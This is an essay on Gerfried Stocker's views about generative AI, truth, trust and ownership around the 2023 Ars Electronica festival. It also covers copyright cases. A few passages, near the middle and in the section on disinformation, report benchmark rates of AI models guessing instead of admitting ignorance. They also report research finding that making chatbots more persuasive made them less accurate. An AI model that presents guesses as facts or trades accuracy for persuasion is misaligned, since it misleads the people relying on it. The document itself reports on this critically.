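# Gerfried Stocker on generative AI, disinformation and the 2023 festival "Who Owns the Truth?"

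## What was the 2023 festival, and why did Stocker ask who owns the truth?

Ars Electronica is an annual festival of art, technology and society in Linz, Austria. The 2023 edition ran from 6 to 10 September under the title "Who Owns the Truth?" (in German, "Wem gehört die Wahrheit?"). Gerfried Stocker, the festival's artistic director, presented the theme on 17 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

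The main venue was POSTCITY, a disused postal distribution center by the main railway station, with 80,000 square meters of usable space. The festival had used the building from 2015 to 2019, left it, supposedly for good, and then spent three years on the campus of Johannes Kepler University. In a closing press release, Ars Electronica (2023) counted more than 88,000 visits, including those to a walk through the city on the evening before the opening. This figure probably counts people who came on several days more than once. The release also counted 1,542 participating artists, scientists, developers, designers and activists from 88 countries, with 650 exhibits and 575 events at POSTCITY and 13 other locations. News.at's *Rückkehr der Ars in die Linzer City bescherte Rekord an Besuchen* (2026) reported a record 125,000 visits for the 2026 edition, which was still under Stocker and spread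 over more than 40 places in the city center.

### Stocker and Ars Electronica

Stocker was born in the Austrian province of Styria in 1964 and trained in audio engineering and telecommunications. According to the Austria-Forum encyclopedia entry *Stocker, Gerfried*, he has been a media artist since 1984 and has also composed for film and theater. He founded x-space, a team that made installations and performances with robots and telecommunications equipment, in 1990 according to the encyclopedia or 1991 according to Ars Electronica's *Gerfried Stocker* (2010). He has been artistic director of Ars Electronica since 1995 and is also co-CEO, a post he shared with Markus Jandl in 2023.

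Stocker runs Ars Electronica, a company of the city of Linz, and the festival is one part of it. The festival began in 1979, and the Prix Ars Electronica, a prize for digital art, followed in 1987. The museum, the Ars Electronica Center, opened in September 1996, as Tips' *Ars Electronica Center Linz feiert 30 Jahre Zukunft zum Anfassen* (2026) reports. Stocker worked out the museum's approach to exhibitions with a small team and, as Salzburger Festspiele's *Gerfried Stocker* records, set up the Futurelab, the in-house research and development department.

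Stocker's account of how Ars Electronica began helps explain why an arts festival would take on a question like this one. In an interview for the podcast Creativity Squared (2023), he described a scientist, an artist and a journalist who could not agree in 1979 whether to hold a scientific conference, an arts event or a big public entertainment, and who settled the matter by putting art, technology and society into the name. He admitted that this was his own humorous version, but he used it to argue that no sector can steer a transformation alone, so everyone has to be brought in.

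### Generative AI in the spring of 2023

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of Austria is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, with a high one for "Vienna". The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Further training uses people's ratings of sample answers to make the model better at responding to questions and instructions.

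This basic procedure doesn't check the answer against the world. It often produces true sentences, because the training text contains many of them, but it produces plausible falsehoods in the same way. Johannes Kepler University (JKU) built its contribution to the 2023 festival around that fact. The organizers called it *Next Truth Prediction*, a play on the technical term "next word prediction", and asked whether probability would soon replace the search for knowledge and truth.

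To build image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, developers add random noise to large numbers of captioned images and train a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's typed description. The result can look like a photograph. Ars Electronica used DALL·E 2 to make the festival's poster image.

By the time Stocker presented the theme, such pictures had fooled people around the world. In Ars Electronica's German press kit, *Who Owns the Truth?* (2023), Klaus Luger, then mayor of Linz, recounted the news of those weeks. He mentioned the fake images of a fashionably dressed Pope (Francis, in a white puffer coat) and of Donald Trump under arrest, the argument over whether leaked secret documents on the war in Ukraine were genuine, and the Chinese government's demand that generative AI respect socialist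 values. He also mentioned a call by more than 1,000 experts for a moratorium on AI. This was an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The list came from Luger, a politician, and Stocker did not repeat it in his own statement. But it shows what the audience at the April press conference would have had in mind.

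### The statement of 17 April

The English press release, Ars Electronica's *Who Owns the Truth?* (2023), contains Stocker's full signed statement. He first asks whether anyone can own truth, whether there is a right to it, and what control and responsibility would come with owning it. He is asking now partly because what he calls "so-called Artificial Intelligence" is developing rapidly, and partly because a small number of people have taken over the management of collective knowledge "in neo-feudalistic fashion". He also sees good reason to doubt that technology is the solution to our problems. He then turns to what he calls the central question, how to make the achievements of science and technology accessible and usable for everyone, and proposes a "digital socialism". He wants a new social contract to deal with the changes of the digital age and, "even more", with the consequences of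 climate change.

The second half is a list of what the festival is about. It has eight subjects before Stocker turns to the artists:

1. Truth as an expression of interpretive authority, the recognized power to say what counts as true, and the need to get used to thinking of truth in the plural.
2. Truthfulness as the basis for valuing something as authentic or original, and what digital technology has already done to those two ideas.
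3. The "collective synchronization of perception", or bringing many people to see things the same way, as a strategy behind fakes and conspiracy theories on social media. Stocker adds the machinations of lobbies and big industry here. His examples are their influence on climate science and the diesel scandal, in which carmakers used software to cheat emissions tests.
4. Freedom of speech: how to deal with obvious liars, up to the highest offices of state, and with people who publish unwelcome truths. He names Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks.
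5. Whether the truth is "acceptable" to people, and how much scientific evidence counts. The German word is *zumutbar*, which is closer to asking whether one can fairly expect people to bear it.
6. Who owns intellectual work and who has a right to the profits, now that machines are moving from automating tasks to generating knowledge and content. Copyright, he writes, was already failing to keep up with digital networks before OpenAI's systems arrived.
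7. The ownership of nature, whose exploitation and destruction he describes as a burden passed on to later generations. In German it is a *Hypothek*, a mortgage.
8. Everything that people believe, fear or hope AI will change.

Only the items on intellectual property and on people's expectations of AI mention the technology. Much of the rest could have appeared in a program from several years earlier. Snowden's disclosures date from 2013 and the diesel scandal from 2015, and disputes over industry's influence on climate science are older still. A reader who didn't know what had happened that winter might take the statement for a text about power over knowledge, with AI as the latest and fastest-moving case.

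Stocker closes by saying that the festival's main aim is to show how artists work on these issues, both with and against technology and society.

### ChatGPT as the motive

Stocker put it differently when Helen Todd, the host of Creativity Squared, asked him before the festival where the theme had come from. He told her the "main motivation" was the explosion of attention to artificial intelligence, and to ChatGPT in particular.

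Stocker was bothered by people's confusion about what large language models are. People were discussing whether these systems were "super magic truth machines", a next generation of database that provides whatever knowledge one wants, or something completely different. He thought the misconceptions were still widespread and distorted what people expected of the technology. His complaint was fair, because these models work by predicting the next word, and someone who takes ChatGPT for a database will treat a fluent answer as a retrieved fact.

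Stocker then placed the new systems in a longer history. Once information becomes digital, he argued, anyone can copy it endlessly, and it is no longer unique or original. The music industry struggled with this when songs no longer needed a record or a CD, though he thought it had since coped very well. With AI, the question shifts from what is real, in the sense of physically existing, to what is true, because machines can now produce "manufactured realities" without falsifying an original.

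The two accounts of whether the festival was about AI can be reconciled. The podcast explains why the question came up in 2023, and the April statement explains how far Stocker wanted it to reach. The podcast's setting may have influenced his answer, since Creativity Squared is about AI and creativity, and Todd had brought up ChatGPT just before she asked about the theme. Later in the conversation, Stocker also talked about growing distrust of science since the Covid pandemic, a cause unrelated to language models. But the timing supports his answer, "main motivation" is a strong phrase, and nothing in the April statement contradicts it. The most plausible reading is that ChatGPT prompted a question whose other parts had existed for years.

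### Which words are Stocker's

A lot of text about the 2023 theme carries Ars Electronica's name, and much of it sounds like Stocker, but two sources give his own words at length, the signed statement and the podcast transcript. The transcript needs to be read with some tolerance, because he was speaking freely in a second language and the transcription is rough. For example, it renders the French *nouvelle vague*, the New Wave in cinema, as "French Lu whale". The introduction on the podcast's page is the producers' summary, not his. *Who Owns the Truth?* (2023), from the business magazine Die Macher, adds one quoted sentence from his talk at the April presentation, that a festival is always an interaction of and with society.

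Stocker's statement exists in slightly different versions. He edited the festival catalogue with Jandl, and the one text listed under his name in its table of contents, on pages 18 and 19, is the April statement almost word for word. The version in Stocker and Jandl (2023), *Who Owns the Truth?*, has two additions that matter a little. In it, truth may belong to someone "or some institution", and copyright no longer provides "any meaningful degree of protection", which is blunter than the April wording. The program booklet, Ars Electronica's *Who Owns the Truth?* (2023), has the same revised text over his signature. The catalogue, which is also free to read online as *Ars Electronica 2023 Festival for Art, Technology, and Society*, does not contain a longer theoretical essay by him.

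Two posts on the Ars Electronica blog are harder to attribute to Stocker. Staff wrote them after talking to him, mixing his phrases with their own explanations. In the first (Ars Electronica, 2023), they repeat most of his list in a looser translation but also call a redistribution of wealth "indispensable", a word he did not use in the statement. Stocker had described the collective synchronization of perception as a strategy for spreading fakes and conspiracy theories. In the second post, *The question of truth*, the staff write that truth itself is "ultimately nothing more than" such a synchronization. That claim is much more radical, and the signed text does not support attributing it to Stocker.

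The press releases from just before the opening are unsigned, so the words are the institution's, though Stocker may well have agreed with them. In Ars Electronica's *Program, tips and overview* (2023), dated 28 August, the press office attributes the choice of theme to war, inflation, disruptive technologies and climate change, and adds, with a quotation from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that truth has always been in crisis. On 6 September, the opening day, Ars Electronica (2023) gave AI far more prominence and warned that bots would speed up the erosion of democracy that social media had begun.

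Ars Electronica's online catalogue index names Stocker as author of a file that combines his two-page editorial with the imprint, the list of sponsors and the festival highlights. This could lead readers to attribute the highlights pages' remarks on truth to him, including a passage that cites Trump as proof that a community breaks apart when it cannot agree on basic facts. Stocker's name appears at the head of the editorial but not on the highlights pages.

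## What did Stocker think generative AI would do to truth and trust?

Stocker thought people would lose the ability to check for themselves what is true and would then have to take somebody else's word for it. He explained this most fully in his conversation with Helen Todd on Creativity Squared, where he called it one of AI's most frightening effects because the outcome is so hard to picture.

### From copies to manufactured realities

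Stocker began with digital copying, which had already done away with the unique original. He said that digitizing information puts it into a new "state of aggregation", a literal translation of *Aggregatzustand*, the German word for a state of matter such as solid, liquid or gas. A song stays the same song when it becomes a file, but it follows different rules.

Stocker said that a fake "always needs some real element that you can fake". A forged Vermeer, for example, depends on there having been a real Vermeer. In his view, generative AI removes this requirement. It can almost instantly produce hundreds of thousands of "manufactured realities" without anyone having to imagine them.

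The distinction is not clear-cut. Stocker's own examples, the false pictures of the Pope and of Donald Trump, are fakes in the old sense, and they worked because both men exist. People also invented realities long before computers. Ars Electronica's *Fakes, conspiracies & the role of AI systems*, a staff post from 2023, opens with a picture from the Great Moon Hoax of 1835, when a New York newspaper reported winged creatures on the moon. Even that story used the name of a real astronomer, John Herschel. AI has reduced the effort required. The hoax took a writer, an engraver and a newspaper, while one person can now produce something far more convincing in minutes.

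### Who can still check?

Stocker said that people in countries like Austria grow up believing they can tell fact from manipulation if they are educated and make the effort. He thought this had worked for quite a long time, though he noted that access to education is unequal even there. He now saw it starting to fail, and expected that as generative AI tools improved, even very well-educated people would be unable to tell the difference by looking.

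Stocker was more worried about what happens when people investigate. In 2023, someone who doubted the picture of the Pope could go online and find evidence within minutes. But this works only while most search results are independent of the fake. Once artificial material has spread through the whole information space, he asked, "where would you go?" He had long thought it useful to learn how software works and how social media platforms make money from advertising, but he no longer thought that would be enough.

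People would therefore need new authorities, institutions or perhaps individuals, whom they could ask. Stocker saw a dangerous lack of them. He still considered the BBC, his example of an older authority, reliable, but he thought that it and public media generally were losing importance. He said people had worried so much about losing privacy that they had overlooked losing the public, meaning what belongs to everybody. Without trusted institutions, the easy solution is to follow the loudest and strongest voice, which he called the most dangerous way.

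In *Fakes, conspiracies & the role of AI systems*, Ars Electronica staff write that the aim of the "collective synchronization of perception" described in the April statement is to gain control of public opinion. Their example of manipulated reporting is a well-known war photograph, cropped so that soldiers seem to be chasing local people. The full picture shows that the supposed soldiers are not soldiers.

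This idea and manufactured realities seem to conflict, since one involves many people believing the same falsehood and the other involves endless versions that nobody agrees on. Stocker did not say how the two fit together, but the loudest voice could connect them, since people who cannot settle what is true are easier for someone who sounds certain to persuade. He came close to this when he told Todd that a society in which everyone believes whatever suits them is very easy to manipulate. He saw this behind "Trumpism", and in different forms all over the world.

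### The Enlightenment and the printing press

Stocker compared the present to the beginning of the Enlightenment. The church had owned the truth, and hardly anyone dared to question it. Then Kepler explained how the planets move, Newton explained gravity, and philosophers such as Descartes built a new picture of the world on scientific findings. Science became the new authority. Since the Covid pandemic, he said, it has become almost fashionable to be skeptical of science too.

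The historical comparison is rough, since Descartes died when Newton was seven, and both Kepler and Newton were devout Christians. But it shows a difference that matters for Stocker's argument, which is that the church's authority gave way to a method that could explain more, whereas nothing comparable is replacing science today. He attributed the spread of conspiracy theories to this lack of orientation. However, he did not want to restore science as an oracle. He said it had always been a misunderstanding to treat science as an absolute authority, and that the mechanistic worldview had contributed to overindustrialization and to the belief that people can manage nature.

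He also warned against his own pessimism. When printing arrived, people said that so many books would confuse everyone and end their culture. "We tend to always see the doomsday", he told Todd, and he would rather people thought about their responsibility to prevent it. The comparison is only partly comforting, because printers also spread libels and handbooks for witch-hunters, and it took generations to build the libraries, scholarly journals and reputable publishers that helped readers decide what to trust.

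### What art is supposed to contribute

Stocker suggested practice in living with ambiguity as at least part of a remedy. He said people usually respond to ambiguity by getting angry and fighting, but art is one of the few areas where it has a place and can even be the source of the excitement. His example was music, where a composer builds tension through dissonance before resolving it. He also said that a manipulator creates a fiction to give people an answer, while an artist creates one so that people can find the right questions.

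Martyna Marciniak's video *Anatomy of Non-Fact* may be an example of what Stocker had in mind. According to staff writing in Ars Electronica's *What's True?* (2025), Marciniak analyzes the fake picture of the Pope in the puffer coat using forensic and historical methods, and has the artificial Pope reflect on truth. A viewer could learn a lot about how such pictures are made and why they convince people.

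Stocker offered no evidence that art makes people better at handling ambiguity, and his musical example fits some problems better than others. Listeners can enjoy an unresolved chord, but a voter who wants to know whether a recording of a candidate is genuine needs an answer, which practice with ambiguity will not provide. Such practice may help more with disputes over values, or with waiting until someone has checked the recording.

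### A communication tool, not a lexicon

In *Fakes, conspiracies & the role of AI systems*, Ars Electronica staff also write that "Chat GPT is not a lexicon [encyclopedia], it is a communication tool". They say it can produce something similar to existing information, but nobody programmed it to tell the truth. They compare using it to talking with friends, who also make assumptions and are sometimes wrong.

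That was good advice in 2023, and the errors have not gone away. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, when it cannot answer a question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

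These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If it fails on 30 questions out of 100, a rate of 59% means about 18 false answers and 12 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 4% means about one false answer. The editors of an encyclopedia leave out what they do not know, and some models now come fairly close to doing the same. The claim that nobody programmed them to tell the truth is therefore too sweeping for 2026, though users usually can't see which kind of model is answering.

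The consequences are clearer when people need one correct fact. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, including one in three from Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

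Stocker asked whom people would turn to when they needed to know whether something was true. Some have turned to chatbots, which are neither public institutions nor especially loud voices.

### Plural truth and hard facts

*The question of truth*, a post that Ars Electronica staff wrote after talking to Stocker, tells readers to accept "that each person has his or her own truth". According to the post, truth is no longer a dogma that experts proclaim, but something that all people must define for themselves. Taken literally, this leaves no reason to object to a fake, because someone who believes the picture of Trump's arrest just has a different truth.

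Stocker's own position is less clear. On Creativity Squared he too said that there is no absolute truth, and in April he had asked people to get used to there being more than one truth. But he also told Todd that besides all possible interpretations "there is still a lot of hard facts", and he called science an extremely important tool because it relies on evidence. He was clearly worried by the attitude that whatever a person wants to be true is true. He wanted people to be open to any possibility and still very clear about right and wrong, and he admitted that even talking about this confused him.

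The most charitable reading is that he meant there can be many interpretations of facts that do not depend on the interpreter. This fits his complaint that the rich industrialized countries are used to owning the authority of interpretation and find it hard to imagine global institutions in which everyone would have an equal say. One can want more people to help interpret the world without thinking that each of them has a separate set of facts. The staff post mentions the plurality but leaves out the idea that the facts are the same for everyone.

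In the press text of 28 August 2023, Ars Electronica's press office quoted Hannah Arendt's 1954 lecture on Socrates, in which she said that mortals cannot have an absolute truth that is the same for everyone and unrelated to the individual. The press office concluded that the continuing argument over what is true and false is the essence of pluralism and democracy, and that the danger comes from a single truth that permits no contradiction.

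Arendt's lecture does not support so strong a claim. She was writing about opinion, which she understood as how the world appears to each person from their own position, and she stressed that the same world appears to everyone. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she explicitly separated factual truth from opinion. People may interpret the outbreak of the First World War in many ways, but she recalls the French statesman Georges Clemenceau's remark that no historian would say Belgium invaded Germany. She wrote that "freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed".

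Arendt recognized the difficulty that troubled the press office. Factual truth has to be acknowledged and cuts off debate, which she considered the essence of political life. She argued that politics must respect this limit, and that courts, universities and the press must be independent enough to defend it. She also thought that when lies consistently replace facts, people lose their bearings in the real world rather than come to believe the lies, which is very close to Stocker's image of the carpet. Her essay supports his fears about AI much better than it supports the slogan of plural truth.

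### How well do people detect synthetic media?

Stocker was largely right about images and voices. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft collected about 287,000 judgments from some 12,500 people who took an online quiz. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better with portraits than with landscapes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported similar results for voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Their listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognized a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

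In these experiments people judged material with little context. Outside a laboratory they can also check who posted a video and whether anyone else has reported the event, so the figures don't measure how often people are deceived in daily life. But a deepfake may still influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Even after a warning that the video was fake, many relied on it when judging the person, including some who believed the warning.

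There is less support for his fear that people will turn to the loudest voice. Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen (2025) ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, some of whom learned how hard it is to tell AI-made images from real ones. These readers then trusted the news less, including that newspaper. But they visited its site 2.5% more often in the following days, and five months later more of them were still subscribers. In *What's True?*, Ars Electronica staff cite research from the Centre for Economic Policy Research that also suggests fakes make trustworthy journalism more valuable. However, people who already read a serious newspaper are the most likely to turn to one, and the experiment doesn't show where people without that habit would go.

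### Has AI changed disinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published a few weeks after the festival. They addressed fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized. On quantity, they argued that there was already far more misinformation than people consume, and that most of it reaches a small group who are looking for it, so producing more would have little effect without more demand. On quality, they pointed out that propagandists could already edit images and often did well with crude material. On personalization, they found little evidence that tailored political messages persuade people much better than ordinary ones.

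Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a year with elections in many countries. They concluded that AI had affected those elections much less than many had predicted, and that better tools do not remove the reasons mass persuasion is still difficult.

This is a serious objection to Stocker, who described a "tsunami" of invented material and said little about who would want it. It is weaker against his point about searching, because someone can ignore almost all the false material online and still be misled when looking for independent confirmation. Neither side focused in 2023 on the risk that AI models could persuade people of false claims in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. The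 methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

OpenAI's account of two influence campaigns offers some evidence for both sides. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

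The comments were plentiful, easy to produce and mostly ignored, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. The articles are closer to Stocker's worry, because a reader looking for a second source might find one of them. But neither operation manufactured a whole reality. The Russians still needed an office and real employees, and both groups relied on the credibility of existing institutions. The account comes from a company describing misuse of its own product, and it covers only operators who got caught.

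Stocker's remark that it is "just the machines" that now make up realities looks least convincing for these two campaigns, in which people used AI to shape public debate in their own interest. Stalder (2026) argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit* that people use AI in this way, and that it is not taking over public debate and will not become autonomous.

### What Stocker has said since

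Stocker used "trust" in another sense when he discussed the theme of the 2024 festival, "HOPE". In the podcast episode *HOPE #1* (2024), he defined hope as trust in ourselves and in society to bring about change, rather than a belief that things will somehow work out.

The following year, Stocker (2025) returned directly to truth in his signed statement for the festival, in *Ars Electronica 2025*. He complains that people no longer define truth as "the agreement of a statement with its subject matter" and now settle for whatever claims come closest to their wishes. That definition is the classical correspondence view of truth. It is much firmer than anything he said in 2023 and hard to reconcile with a personal truth for everyone. He also returns to the loud voice, with people "worshipping the shadow interpreters" in Plato's cave. He now adds that truth erodes first and then trust, perhaps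 the most important thing holding a society together. But he blames the profit-driven algorithms of social media for this and does not mention generative AI.

He did discuss synthetic media in an interview that Ars Electronica (2025) published before the same festival. Asked about an AI-generated video of the Gaza Strip that Trump had shared, he called it a targeted distortion and a new form of propaganda, subtler than a megaphone and much harder to see through. The example was odd, because few viewers can have taken the video for footage of Gaza. It includes a giant golden statue of Trump, and one of its makers, Solo Avital, told The Guardian that he had meant it as satire. Stocker's broader point still holds, because he saw the great danger in the erosion of a shared understanding of reality, when anyone can claim anything and every claim gets the same attention. He again warned against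 alarmism, suggesting that Elon Musk and Sam Altman profit from the fears they voice, and called for critical awareness, "a kind of digital immune system".

Ars Electronica's unsigned *Zukunft beginnt Negotiating Humanity* (2026) is more tentative. The press office writes that we have no idea whether or how chatbots and AI agents will speed up the erosion of our shared reality. In the sentence it quotes from his own text on the 2026 festival, Stocker describes the future as a space of possibility and does not mention truth.

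Stocker had to apply his ideas about ambiguity to a hard case in June 2026, when a jury gave one of the festival's main prizes to the British group Forensic Architecture for *A Cartography of Genocide*, an interactive map and an 827-page report on Israel's conduct in Gaza. In a statement published under his name (Ars Electronica, 2026), he asks when a war becomes genocide and when criticism of that war becomes antisemitism, and says that art is not the authority to decide. He says art can offer a space where people state irreconcilable positions, and that democracy depends on their ability to endure this tension. He respected the jury's decision but did not want it to go unchallenged. His approach makes sense for disputes over what to call events and how to judge them. But whether a particular attack took place at the spot marked on the map is a question of fact, and Arendt did not want such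 questions treated as matters of opinion.

Stocker does not object to synthetic footage in itself. In Ö1's *Ars Electronica 2026* (2026), he praised another prizewinner, Andrew Herzog's film *Deer Hunter*, for combining archive material with AI-generated images to tell a complex and sensitive family story. Herzog places a machine-made deer in real landscapes, in scenes that look like documentary film.

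## Who did Stocker think should own and control AI?

Stocker thought everyone should benefit from AI, because companies build it from what everyone has written, drawn and discovered. He had fairly definite ideas about who should supervise those companies but was much vaguer about who should own what they make.

### The collective raw material

In his April statement, Stocker describes AI as a tool that depends heavily on the "globally collective 'raw material'" of knowledge and creativity. He says that stopping AI systems from harming anyone is vitally important but not enough, because such a tool must also serve everybody. His complaint about the neo-feudal management of knowledge is part of the same argument. AI companies sell a product that would not exist without knowledge they did not make, much as feudal lords charged peasants to work land the lords had not made.

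Developers did train the models of 2023 on websites, books, encyclopedias and forum posts, and most of the people who wrote them did not know. But people don't normally owe anything to those whose work they learn from. A novelist has read hundreds of books and owes their authors no share of her royalties. Stocker needs a further reason, and the best candidate is his complaint that AI is concentrated in a few companies. Only they can afford to train a model on so much of what people have written, and they can then sell the result back to those people, sometimes in competition with them.

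In Ars Electronica's first blog post on the theme, staff ask whether society can justify funding the development and training of AI systems "while privatizing the outcome". That description only partly fits ChatGPT, because private investors, mainly Microsoft, paid for most of the computing. It fits Stable Diffusion better. Researchers at German public universities developed the method, and LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled the collection of images. Stability AI, the London company that supplied computing power, raised about $100 million two months after the model's release, although anyone could download the model for free.

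### From digital humanism to digital socialism

A year earlier, Stocker was still talking about digital humanism, the view that people should design technology around human needs, rights and dignity. In the interview *Wir leben in einer Zeitenwende* ("We are living at a turning point"; Paterno and Stocker, 2022), he called the debate about it urgently necessary. He said society had to ensure that people pursued technology above all for the common good, and not for its own sake or only to make money and cut costs. He added that this was going much too slowly for him.

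The common good was therefore already part of Stocker's thinking in 2022. Digital socialism adds the question of who profits. Stocker in 2023 would object to a chatbot if all the money went to a few shareholders, whereas a digital humanist might accept it as long as it was honest, respected its users' privacy and treated them with dignity.

The term was already in use before Stocker adopted it. Randeria (2021) interviewed the writer Evgeny Morozov about his 2019 article "Digital Socialism? The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data". Morozov was interested in whether digital feedback could help coordinate an economy without relying entirely on market prices. Stocker did not propose this. In "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason" (2022), Morozov rejected the feudal comparison, arguing that the big technology companies invest and compete much as other capitalists do.

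Stocker explains digital socialism only as a "commonwealth" and a "social contract". He does not say how people would receive their share, or whether states, cooperatives or users would own the models, or whether the present companies would keep them and pay more tax. These details matter because free access to a chatbot would not help a translator who has lost her work to it, while a tax could pay for her retraining without changing who owns the models. It is fairer to read his proposal as a goal than as a plan, since he admitted that the task was "nearly insurmountable" and presented it as a vision that a festival should stand for.

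Others filled in some of the gaps. In *Wahrheit und Gemeinwohl* (2023), an episode of its festival podcast, the Austrian public radio station Ö1 suggested that digital socialism could include an unconditional basic income. The wording was Ö1's, not Stocker's. In *Digital Socialism and Truth Ownership in a Time of Pervasive AI* (2023), the sociologist Antonio Casilli announces an interview on the subject for the same podcast. He studies the poorly paid workers who label data for AI companies. Their labor also goes into the models, though Stocker does not mention it in his statement. The festival program included a more definite proposal, *Collectivize Facebook*, an artistic and legal campaign to put that company under public control.

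### Objections to shared ownership

Nobody could work out what each person has contributed to a model, but a shared claim does not require this. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue, whether or not they helped produce the oil. The comparison has a weak point, because training on a text does not use it up the way burning oil does. People who want an AI dividend therefore have to base their case on unfair advantage or lost work.

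At one debate, a speaker from the young socialist organization JUSO called for nationalizing the big technology companies. Barmettler, commenting on the debate, replied that this solves the wrong problem. In his view, the real concerns are how companies collect data and what biases their models acquire in training. He is right that a state-owned company could handle data just as badly and train models that are just as biased. But Stocker also cared about who gets the money, which depends heavily on who owns the companies.

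A more awkward objection for a festival about truth is that a government that owned the most popular chatbots could greatly influence what people believe, and many governments would do so. Stocker's best answer would be his rule that no institution can oversee itself, which applies to states as much as to companies. Publicly owned models would need something like the independence of a good public broadcaster, but he thought public broadcasters were already losing their importance.

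Achim Wambach, president of the German economic research institute ZEW, shares the worry about concentration but prefers a different remedy. In *The AI Act Shouldn't Stifle the Market Dynamics*, he calls for faster, more market-oriented regulation and better conditions for European companies, to prevent new oligopolies. More competition would probably lower prices and weaken the dominant companies. It would not give a share to the people who supplied the raw material, because a larger number of companies could ignore them just as easily.

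### Copyright and creative work

Stocker's complaint that copyright was falling behind has some basis. Copyright protects particular works, not facts or styles. Unlike an ordinary copy, a generated picture may draw on millions of works without reproducing a recognizable part of any of them.

However, his skepticism about copyright is hard to reconcile with his concern for creative workers' profits. If creativity is a collective raw material, an illustrator who demands payment for the use of her drawings is claiming part of it as private property. If she wins, the money goes to her and other rights holders, not to everyone. Stocker did not say whether he would prefer the money to go to rights holders or to everyone.

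Ars Electronica's own practice was just as unsettled. The poster image came from DALL·E 2, a product of OpenAI, the company Stocker had named in his remark on copyright. According to the imprint of Ars Electronica's 2023 catalogue, the cover came from the same system. If a typed description was the only human contribution, the picture probably has no copyright, because Austrian law protects only a person's own intellectual creation. Two years later, Ars Electronica (2025) forbade text and data mining of its catalogue under section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder objects. The festival had therefore used a generator trained on other people's pictures and later objected to the mining of its own catalogue, though the notice may be a publisher's standard wording, and an arts festival has good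 reason to try out a tool it is discussing.

In *The question of truth*, Ars Electronica staff compare the dispute to the 1930s, when the musicians' union resisted records and sound films for fear that they would end its members' careers. The staff point out that today there are records, radio, television and streaming. Music survived, but thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs. In 1942 the American union went on strike against the record companies and won a royalty on new recordings, which went into a fund that paid musicians to give free public concerts. The strike is a better precedent for Stocker's argument than the staff's comparison, because the public and the displaced workers both got something from the new technology.

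Stocker expected AI to replace many kinds of what he called content production. On Creativity Squared, he distinguished this from art, which he described as investigation and research that goes beyond the obvious. He did not think it was enough to press a few buttons and make something that looks or sounds nice. He was sure that artists who embraced AI would find much more interesting uses for it than the early experiments of 2023, and he saw their work as one of the few ways to reduce AI's dangers.

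The distinction is a reasonable description of good art, but it doesn't help much with income. Many artists pay for their investigations by producing content, such as illustrations, advertising music or festival posters. If AI takes over these routine jobs, artists may lose the money that supported their art.

### What two courts decided

Copyright has since proved more useful in court than Stocker expected. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model had memorized the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The ruling was open to appeal. In 2024 GEMA had already proposed that providers of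 generative AI for music pay 30% of their net income for a license.

Bartz v Anthropic had a different outcome. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company over books it had used for its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in California that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a license. He found that fair use did not cover building a permanent library out of millions of pirated copies. The company then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

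So copyright still has some force. The Munich court used it against memorized lyrics, and the California court used it against pirated books. Neither case created a general right to a share of AI's profits. People whose blog posts or forum answers helped train the same models got nothing from the settlement.

### Tractor data and autonomization

The staff's other example of ownership in *The question of truth* is a tractor whose sensors collect data on soil and weather over months and years. According to the staff, who do not name the manufacturer, the company first told farmers that they owned the data but would have to pay to get it. After the farmers objected, the company found a better business model, using the data to predict harvests and selling the forecasts to financial analysts, who can make money from them and influence the economics of farming.

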